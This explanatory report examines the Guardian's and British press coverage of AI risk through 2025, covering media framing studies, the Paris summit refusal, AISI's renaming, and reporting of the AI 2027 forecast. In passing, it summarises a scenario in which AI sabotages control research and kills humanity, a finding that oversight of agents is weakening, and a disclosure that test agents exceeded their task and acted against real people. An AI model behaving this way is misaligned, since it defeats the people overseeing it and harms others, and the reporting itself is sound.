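# The Guardian's coverage of AI risk in 2025

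## How had the Guardian and the British press covered AI risk before 2025?

The Guardian, founded more than two centuries ago as the Manchester Guardian, is a left-leaning British daily newspaper with a worldwide online readership. Its owner, Guardian Media Group, publishes both the paper and theguardian.com. In 2025 its reporters covered arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. That year, governments met in Paris for an AI summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and a group of forecasters published a scenario called AI 2027. A book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would cause human extinction. The Guardian had covered the subject before, and British newspapers had printed such warnings since at least 2007. Researchers have since sorted and counted thousands of these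 newspapers' articles on AI.

### Extinction and present harms

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a London School of Economics dissertation on British newspapers, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of existential risk. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The term ordinarily means human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. For AI, the worry usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks. Such systems would help design better ones, and the improvements would compound until the resulting AI was far more capable than its makers. If its goals differed from theirs, they might be unable to correct it.

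Horváthová describes a community of AI ethics researchers who see the existential-risk debate as a distraction from workplace surveillance, discriminatory algorithms and the exploitation of workers. In a 2024 paper quoted in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that promises of an AI utopia and warnings of an AI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", and that both draw public scrutiny away from the harm AGI developers are causing now.

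Others reply that extinction can't be undone, so even a modest chance of it might deserve a place beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics placed it there in a short public statement in May 2023. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether columns on extinction draw readers' attention away from problems such as biased hiring software, which researchers have since tested by experiment.

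### Warnings in British newspapers, 2007 to 2023

In June 2023 Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database for articles that combined the phrase "existential risk" with AI, and reported the results in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in UK newspapers. The earliest British one was a 2007 Daily Telegraph piece about a television series. For years afterwards the coverage focused on a few people, chiefly Bostrom and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012. From about 2015 it also focused on Elon Musk.

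The Guardian articles that Nerlich excerpts took different views of AI risk. In January 2015 the paper reported computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt's view that quite stupid programs could become an existential risk if they ran at scale, much as viruses do harm without thinking. In June 2016 it ran a long piece on Bostrom, who compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. In August 2017 its report on Musk's call for a ban on autonomous weapons added that people thought AI's destructive potential was distant. In April 2020 it profiled Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who thinks AI is more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, and on 30 May 2023 it reported the statement on extinction.

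Nerlich's search shows when the vocabulary came into use and who introduced it. It is less reliable for measuring the amount of coverage, since an article about AI taking over the world may not contain the words "existential risk". Still, the results show a clear jump in 2023, before the British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that autumn.

### How researchers measure coverage

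Researchers use content analysis to measure how often a newspaper covers a subject and with what emphasis, which excerpts alone cannot show. They collect many articles by a fixed rule, sort each one into categories and count the results. They often study framing, the choice of which parts of a story to stress, which influences how readers see it. For example, one accurate report on facial recognition might lead with a suspect the technology helped to catch, and another with an innocent person police arrested because of it.

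Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, automated most of this work. They gathered 3,098 articles, dated January 2010 to May 2021, from the Guardian (1,249, the largest share), the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo. Software reduced each article to its nouns, verbs and adjectives, then weighted every word by how common it was in that article and how rare elsewhere. This measure, TF-IDF, usually multiplies the word's frequency in the article by log(N/n), where N is the number of articles and n the number that contain the word. "Patient" therefore gets a high weight in a story about hospitals, while words found in almost every article get a weight near zero.

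A clustering algorithm then sorted articles with similar weights into 14 groups, and the researchers named each group, or frame, based on its top ten words. To identify risks, they used a list of phrases such as "fake news" or "privacy intrusion". As a check, two people coded 210 articles by hand, and their frames matched the software's 90% of the time.

The most common frame was robots in culture, with 691 articles, compared with 564 for AI research. The number of articles framed around governance rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four listed risks. Data bias appeared in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621, and disinformation in far fewer.

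Nguyen and Hekman also scored tone, with negative numbers for more critical language. The New York Times averaged −0.15, the Guardian −0.02, Wired 0.08 and Gizmodo 0.32. They concluded that the two mainstream papers were slightly more critical than the technology titles, and suggested left-leaning politics as a possible reason. The Guardian's own score gives little support for this, because an average of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.01 is neutral.

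Extinction was not among the four risks, so the study cannot show how often the Guardian warned of it. The frame and risk counts also combine all four outlets, two of which are technology titles. The sample ends 18 months before the event that changed the volume of coverage.

### Headlines after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the twelve months around the launch. They found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and that journalists linked AI more closely with danger and risk.

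The most direct evidence for Britain comes from Roe and Perkins (2023), *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They collected 671 headlines from UK news outlets between January and May 2023, including 97 from the Guardian, and sorted them by hand into themes they developed as they read.

| Theme of headline | Guardian (97) | All UK outlets (671) |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 32% | 37% |
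| Explanation | 37% | 26% |
| Negative capabilities (errors, misuse) | 14% | 11% |
| Positive capabilities | 5% | 13% |
| Experiments by journalists | 6% | 4% |
| Humour | 5% | 4% |
| Unclassified | 0% | 5% |

On these figures, the Guardian explained more than its rivals and was a little less alarming. Half of the Daily Star's headlines and 47% of those in The Times fell under "impending danger". The Guardian also had the smallest share of good news of any outlet. These comparisons are weak evidence because the numbers are small. Moving five of the 97 headlines into the danger category would close the gap with the national figure. The category is also broad. It includes an Independent headline about Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk, which is a serious risk but not an existential one.

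Roe and Perkins were partly checking a 2018 study of 760 British articles on AI, in which J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. Five years later, Roe and Perkins found few significant differences of that kind. They suggest that the Guardian leaned towards ethical problems, and cite its headlines on negative capabilities. But the Independent (19%) and the Daily Mail (23%) had larger shares of such headlines, so the evidence for this is weak.

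Sanguinetti and Palomo seem to have reached a less flattering result. They scored 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, dated June 2022 to May 2023, for what they call AI anxiety, the unease that comes from portraying AI as a sort of alien, opaque and independent of the people who make it. The score depends on nine features of a headline. Some concern AI directly, such as whether it is the grammatical subject, whether it performs human actions, and whether the headline mentions a threat such as obsolescence or an uprising. Others are marks of clickbait, including questions, pronouns and easy wording. A headline also scores higher if it names few real people or places. The researchers used a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to condense the nine features into three combinations that capture much of the variation between headlines. They then added these together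 and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

The Guardian had one of the three highest anxiety scores, along with the Manchester Evening News and the New York Times. After ChatGPT's release its score fell by 6.23%, although it was publishing almost five times as many AI headlines as before. The combined score of the five national papers fell by 6.82%, while that of the five regional papers rose by 61.41%. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the Guardian's high score to its international stories, which name fewer specific people and places, to critical opinion pieces by well-known writers, and to headlines written for search engines.

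Whether the Guardian was calmer or more anxious than its peers depends on the choice of peers and the measure of anxiety. Roe and Perkins compared it with British papers, while Sanguinetti and Palomo compared it mostly with continental ones. Their measures differ even more. A headline can score as anxious because it is a readable question in the future tense, regardless of what it says about catastrophe.

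A more serious problem with the anxiety index is that its designers assume talk of AI destroying civilisation is a misconception, and hold up Gebru's own institute as a model of realism. A high score therefore cannot show that a newspaper exaggerated the risk of extinction unless one already agrees with them about that risk. Their reliability statistic for the combined features was also modest, at 0.587 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and some regional papers contributed very few headlines.

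### The Guardian's place in the largest sample

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed the full text of articles rather than their headlines, which can misrepresent them. The researchers searched a global news database with 40 AI-related keywords and could download 31,252 articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to find the 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarise each effect and assign it to one of seven categories of risk. The model scored 0.90 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy when tested on 300 effects that the researchers had labelled themselves.

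The Guardian dominates the British part of this sample. Of the 2,114 UK articles that reported a negative effect, 803 (38%) came from theguardian.com. The Telegraph was next with 288. This is probably partly because the researchers could not download articles behind paywalls, and the Guardian does not have one. Their picture of the British press is therefore tilted towards the Guardian, which is useful for this report but would be a flaw for most other purposes.

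Misuse by malicious actors, which includes disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, appeared in 38.0% of the British articles. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 36.8%, discrimination and toxic content in 21.2%, and safety failures and limitations of AI systems in 18.9%, or 400 articles. An article could count under several headings.

This scheme has no separate category for existential risk. Stories about AI pursuing goals against human interests count as safety failures, but so do stories about chatbots that are merely unreliable or hard to interpret, and it is unknown how many of those 400 stories are of the first kind. A story about someone using AI to build a weapon of mass destruction could go under misuse. The researchers compared outlets by politics only for the United States, not for Britain.

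A companion paper by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 27 countries over the same period and treated existential risk as a separate category, including extinction, loss of control and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects, and in 9.0% of those from Europe. Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6%. Across the whole sample, right-leaning outlets raised existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

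GPT-4o was much less reliable at this finer sorting. Its overall score across categories was 0.60, so the exact figures are unreliable. The broad proportions are more believable: roughly one article in eleven on AI's harms in Europe touched on existential risk, while about half dealt with subjects such as jobs and elections. There is no sign in these counts that editors let existential risk crowd out other topics, though the counts don't capture which stories made the front page.

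### Into 2025

All of these academic samples end before 2025. The one set of figures that extends into that year comes from Vuelio, a company that sells media monitoring. *How to manage your reputation in a world transformed by AI* (2025) uses UK data from 15 April 2024 to 15 April 2025 and describes growing attention to AI's bias and its threat to jobs. The data mix online news with television, podcasts, forums and posts on X and Reddit, so they are weak evidence about newspapers and support no firm conclusion about the Guardian.

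On 14 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership with Guardian Media Group. ChatGPT would offer its users, then 300 million a week, extended summaries of Guardian journalism with attribution and links, and the publisher would roll out ChatGPT Enterprise across its business. The trade publication Press Gazette reported that the Guardian would be paid for the use of its work. The deal gave the paper a commercial tie to one of the companies whose risks it was reporting on. That is a reason to keep the deal in mind when reading its coverage of OpenAI, but it is not evidence that the deal changed any story.

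## How were the Paris refusal and the renamed safety institute reported?

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on AI that France, China and India all signed. Three days later, on the day OpenAI announced its partnership with the Guardian's owner, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute, abbreviated AISI under both names, tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Several journalists saw the two decisions as a retreat from AI safety, although the statement contained very little about safety and the renamed institute went on studying how people might lose control of AI.

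### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It admitted only 100 people, from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The declaration's 29 signatories, including the US and China, acknowledged that AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do not do what people intend.

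At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, companies promised to develop safety frameworks setting out how they would manage the risks of their most advanced models. Governments agreed to identify the point at which a model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and opened it to more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected the organisers to respect the process that began at the Bletchley summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, he complained that they had cut discussion of risk almost entirely. Participants met in hotels around the city to present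 work on security threats and company safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that grew out of Bletchley, was discussed in a back room.

### The Paris statement

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full text. It lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy and ethical AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. The pledge was non-binding and its associated projects were modest. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

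The statement has one three-sentence paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the spread of false information). The statement contains nothing on thresholds for severe risk, government testing of models or loss of control.

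A draft dated 30 January, which appeared in Transformer's *Leaked* the week before the summit, matches the final text almost word for word, so the wording was not a last-minute compromise. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the US had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the US got only the first of these, and the January draft had already left out existential risk.

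The 60 listed signatories are 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Many news reports gave the total as 60 countries.

### Why the US and Britain refused

JD Vance, the US vice president, addressed the summit on 11 February. According to the transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and complained that people at such conferences were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse". He made four main points:

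- American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the US would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for censorship.
- AI would create jobs and would never replace human beings.

Vance also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its data protection law, the GDPR. CSIS reports that the US objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

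The British government gave different reasons. A spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address "harder questions" about national security. The minister responsible for AI was even vaguer, saying there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", as Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported that evening in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

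Members of the House of Lords tried to find out which areas. One asked whether the government intended to suggest any amendments. Vallance (2025), a science minister, repeated the two reasons in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, and suggested no amendments. On 29 April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the February explanation almost unchanged when asked a similar question. None of these answers identifies a sentence that the government objected to.

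Politico had reported on 10 February that Britain would not sign, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025), so Vance's speech the next day can't have caused the decision. Britain could still have been following American wishes, since Transformer had already predicted that US officials were unlikely to sign.

### The Guardian's account, at second hand

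Two technology sites summarised the Guardian's story about the refusals. These second-hand accounts can't show which facts the Guardian put first or how much space it gave them. The fuller one, Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, credits the Guardian with reporting that both countries had declined to sign a declaration pledging an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, and with quoting the British spokesperson's reasons.

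Silicon UK also relays the government's denials. When asked whether Britain wanted to follow the US lead, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson reportedly replied that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". A government source denied that Britain was trying to curry favour. Other parts of the article are harder to trace to the Guardian, including an argument over open-source AI between the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese official. Fu said open-source models could be easier to regulate, while Bengio thought they could be easier to exploit, though he accepted that their faults were easier to spot. The article also wrongly describes the AI Safety Institute as an international body.

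eWeek adds that the Guardian reported Vance's criticism of European regulation and his reluctance to cooperate with China. It also presents a remark that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests" as something Starmer's representative told the Guardian. This was probably not a scoop. In The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*, the spokesman makes nearly the same remark to reporters at Westminster.

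The fact-checking charity Full Fact says the Guardian also reported its criticism of the refusal. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. His main concern was misinformation. Full Fact also lists the BBC and Computer Weekly among the outlets that reported his statement, and the BBC's story does quote it, which makes the claim about the Guardian easier to believe.

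Judging from these fragments, the Guardian seems to have treated the refusals as a diplomatic split over ethical AI, with Britain's relationship to Donald Trump's government as a secondary issue. Other outlets emphasised different points. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, highlighted China's signature and Vance's warnings about "authoritarian" regimes. It gave Britain's reasons one short paragraph and commented that the British government was "less forthcoming" than the US.

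Semafor, a US news site, focused on the contrast between strict European rules and Washington's hands-off approach. Its headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), was misleading because it implied that the two countries had turned down commitments on safety, and the declaration contained almost none. The words "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", which Silicon UK takes from the Guardian, describe the declaration much better.

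The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted the widest range of opinion. Besides Full Fact, it quoted UKAI, a trade body that cautiously welcomed the refusal, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI research group, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The second-hand accounts of the Guardian's coverage mention nobody outside government defending the refusal, though a summary could easily leave such a person out.

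### Safety campaigners who opposed signing

Full Fact assumed that a government serious about safe AI would have signed the Paris statement. Many of the people most worried about catastrophic risk thought such a government would have refused, or at least that the statement was worthless. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, urged countries not to sign because the text was extremely vague and lacked ambition.

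Others had made similar complaints to Transformer about the draft. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, said it had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought that if the US had no interest in signing, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too.

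People other than those who worry about extinction also raised these objections. UKTN quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that the declaration offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the agreement did "almost nothing" to make AI safer. In *Expert Comment*, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, agreed with the critics about what the declaration left out, but welcomed it as a shift away from the earlier summits' focus on safety. Their view is part of the long-running dispute over present and future harms.

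Signing would have committed Britain to little, so refusing can't have set safety back very far. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet go further and suggest that the refusal could show willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. This has some support, since Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic". But a government defending Bletchley would presumably have wanted stronger wording on safety, and Vallance proposed none when asked about amendments. UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

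The refusal is weak evidence of Britain's attitude to safety in either direction. The organisers had already caused a clearer setback for safety by drafting a statement that ignored the thresholds governments had promised in Seoul.

### The renaming of AISI

Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK Government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

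Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That isn't quite right, because AISI had looked at how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services*. It had even invited grant applications on these subjects. Kyle assigned the work on bias to other programmes in his department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

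It was less clear at first what would happen to research on loss of control. Meyer wrote that AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok", a reasonable inference on the day because the press release did not mention loss of control. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* went further, reporting that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

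It was also wrong. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he said that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The new remit thus dropped bias and free speech, added crime, and kept loss of control.

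Some reporters attributed the change to American politics. Axios (2025) connected it with the Trump administration's move away from safety, and quoted Vance's remark in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. It also quoted Kyle, who called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump. Kyle's wording resembles Vance's, but the letter to Onwurah shows that Kyle took seriously a risk Vance had dismissed.

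Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the US research institute AI Now, made a different criticism, which focused on AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She argued that the most advanced models create security problems themselves, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear such systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. She had some grounds for concern about those partnerships, since the government announced the new name together with an agreement to explore how Anthropic, whose models AISI evaluates, could help improve public services.

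How the Guardian covered the renaming is unknown, because repeated searches found no independent description of a Guardian report on it. The closest source found is Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, about a planned law that would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing. Computing reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly for fear of an American backlash, and cited a senior Labour source who told the Guardian there were still "no hard proposals". The delay probably mattered more to AISI than its new name did, since without such a law it had to rely on companies' cooperation.

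### AISI's work under its new name

Meyer had asked AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, why the institute no longer focused on future AI getting out of control. Its publications since then show that it never stopped. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". A UK Government factsheet on that report lists the Alignment Project as one of AISI's programmes. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

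The most direct evidence is *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), which examined whether people can still catch AI agents doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The paper also states, "Alignment is not solved".

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability, which had internet access, had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting the agents' internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

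## Did the Guardian report the AI 2027 forecast accurately?

On 3 April 2025, five writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. The Guardian article that can be assessed appeared on 6 January 2026, just after the year ended, and reported that the lead author had delayed his timeline. The main evidence about its contents is a complaint from the forecasters it covered, so any account of it is second-hand and one-sided. If they described it correctly, the article was right that the forecast had moved later but exaggerated by how much, a mistake the forecasters had made easy to make.

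### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, worked on the timelines, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The other authors were Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

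The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are assistants that often bungle simple jobs. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research, and by early 2026 they speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. In early 2027, AI is close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals its model, which tightens the race between the two countries. AI then speeds up its own improvement, and this "intelligence explosion" takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

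Meanwhile the models develop goals that differ from those of their makers. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research into controlling it, and someone resigns and leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI builds successors that share its own goals, spreads through business and government, and sets up factories where robots make more robots. The United States and China agree a deal to end their rivalry, but neither country's AI is working for its own side. In 2030 the AI uses a bioweapon to kill almost all humans. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test the new method, which turns out to work.

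In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland agreed that people in the hopeful ending get luckier than they should. The AI 2027 team had tried to write a hopeful ending that left more time to solve the problem, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. They included a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

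### Early attention

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. AI Futures Project's blog post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists some of the coverage, including a New York Times podcast, the American broadcaster Glenn Beck, and several YouTube channels and bloggers, but nothing from the Guardian.

The Guardian's absence from the list does not show that it ignored the scenario. The authors called the list a selection, and it consists mostly of podcasts, videos and blog posts. It also leaves out an article that the New York Times published the day the scenario appeared. At most, the list suggests that the authors gave the Guardian no interview in those weeks that they thought worth mentioning.

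### The article of January 2026

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian covered it under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

Other outlets soon carried similar stories. On 7 January, eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) both contrasted the original 2027 date with a later forecast of autonomous AI work in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. They cited some of the same experts, so they may share a source. But neither named the Guardian, and neither is good evidence of its wording.

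The forecasters replied on 27 January, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the American magazine Inc, and criticised the Washington Post as well. They accused the Guardian of three errors:

- It implied that they had been confident that an AI milestone, such as AGI or superintelligence, would arrive in 2027.
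- It compared their old modal year, the single likeliest one, with a date that the new model produced from median settings.
- It implied that the date the model's website displayed by default was Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's settings.

The first accusation is hard to judge without the text of the Guardian's article. The article's headline doesn't include a year, and it does include the word "possible". Inc's headline was much worse, because Inc reported that Kokotajlo predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, humanity goes extinct in 2030, and only in one ending.

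The Guardian's headline has a different weakness, which the forecasters did not mention. It links the delay to the destruction of humanity, but the new forecasts were about when AI would reach certain levels of ability. eWeek noted that the update did not try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity.

No reply from the Guardian to the forecasters is on record. A commenter on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked whether they had contacted the press. One forecaster answered that they had written to each publication's contact address and that only one had responded, denying that anything was wrong with its article. The forecaster did not name the publication.

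### Why the likeliest year can come before the median

The second accusation depends on the difference between a forecast's mode and its median. The mode is the single most likely year for an event, and the median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster sees a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. The median is often later than the mode in forecasts of new technology, because a technology can't arrive before today but could arrive decades after the most likely year.

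In its post about reactions to the scenario, the AI Futures Project discussed a version imagined by a writer called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The project agreed that this could happen, and said that such shocks were part of the reason its median was later than its mode.

If each of the three shocks has a 30% chance of happening, an author who always picks the more likely outcome will leave out all of them. But if the shocks are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%.

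A future without shocks is still the most likely single outcome. A crash with no war or unrest has a chance of about 15% (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7), and all three shocks together have a chance of less than 3%. An author can therefore write the most probable story and still think the odds are about two to one that something will delay it. In practice, the shocks would not be fully independent, since a war over Taiwan could easily crash the stock market. If they tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than 66%.

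The number that the Guardian allegedly compared with the old mode was a third kind of figure. The new model has many inputs, each with a range of plausible values. The forecasters can run it thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges and take the median of the results, or run it once with every input at its median. The two methods can give quite different dates. For example, if AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the single run gives 2030. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

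### The like-for-like comparison

A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic. The AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI, which it defines more strictly than usual, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
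| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the forecasters assume, the delay was about two and a half years. Comparing 2027 with 2034 makes it seven years. The 2034 date seems to have come from Lifland's settings, and it was for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI. Lifland's AGI median was about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo was a serious mistake.

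Still, the forecast did move later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and gave his own date as around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A change of two and a half years in nine months is large, and the Guardian had good reason to report it.

The exaggerated version was still circulating in October 2026. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the website Auton AI News, Voss (2026) wrote that in January Kokotajlo had changed his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. He had actually changed it from "around 2030" to December 2030, and had since moved it earlier.

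### How much the title was to blame

The forecasters accepted some responsibility. They called the comparison of their old mode with the new result "wrong, but tricky", because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also said people other than journalists had found the changes hard to follow.

The title made matters worse, because readers of a forecast called *AI 2027* will naturally assume that its authors expect something to happen in 2027. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In the introduction to the PDF edition, they warned that "much of this is guesswork" and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. They did not explain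 there how that longer period related to a story set mainly in 2027.

The year in the title was also Kokotajlo's median from December 2022 until January 2025. He moved his median to 2028 in February, two months before the scenario came out, so someone who read the title as his median was only slightly out of date. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team still thought 2027 was at least close to the most likely year.

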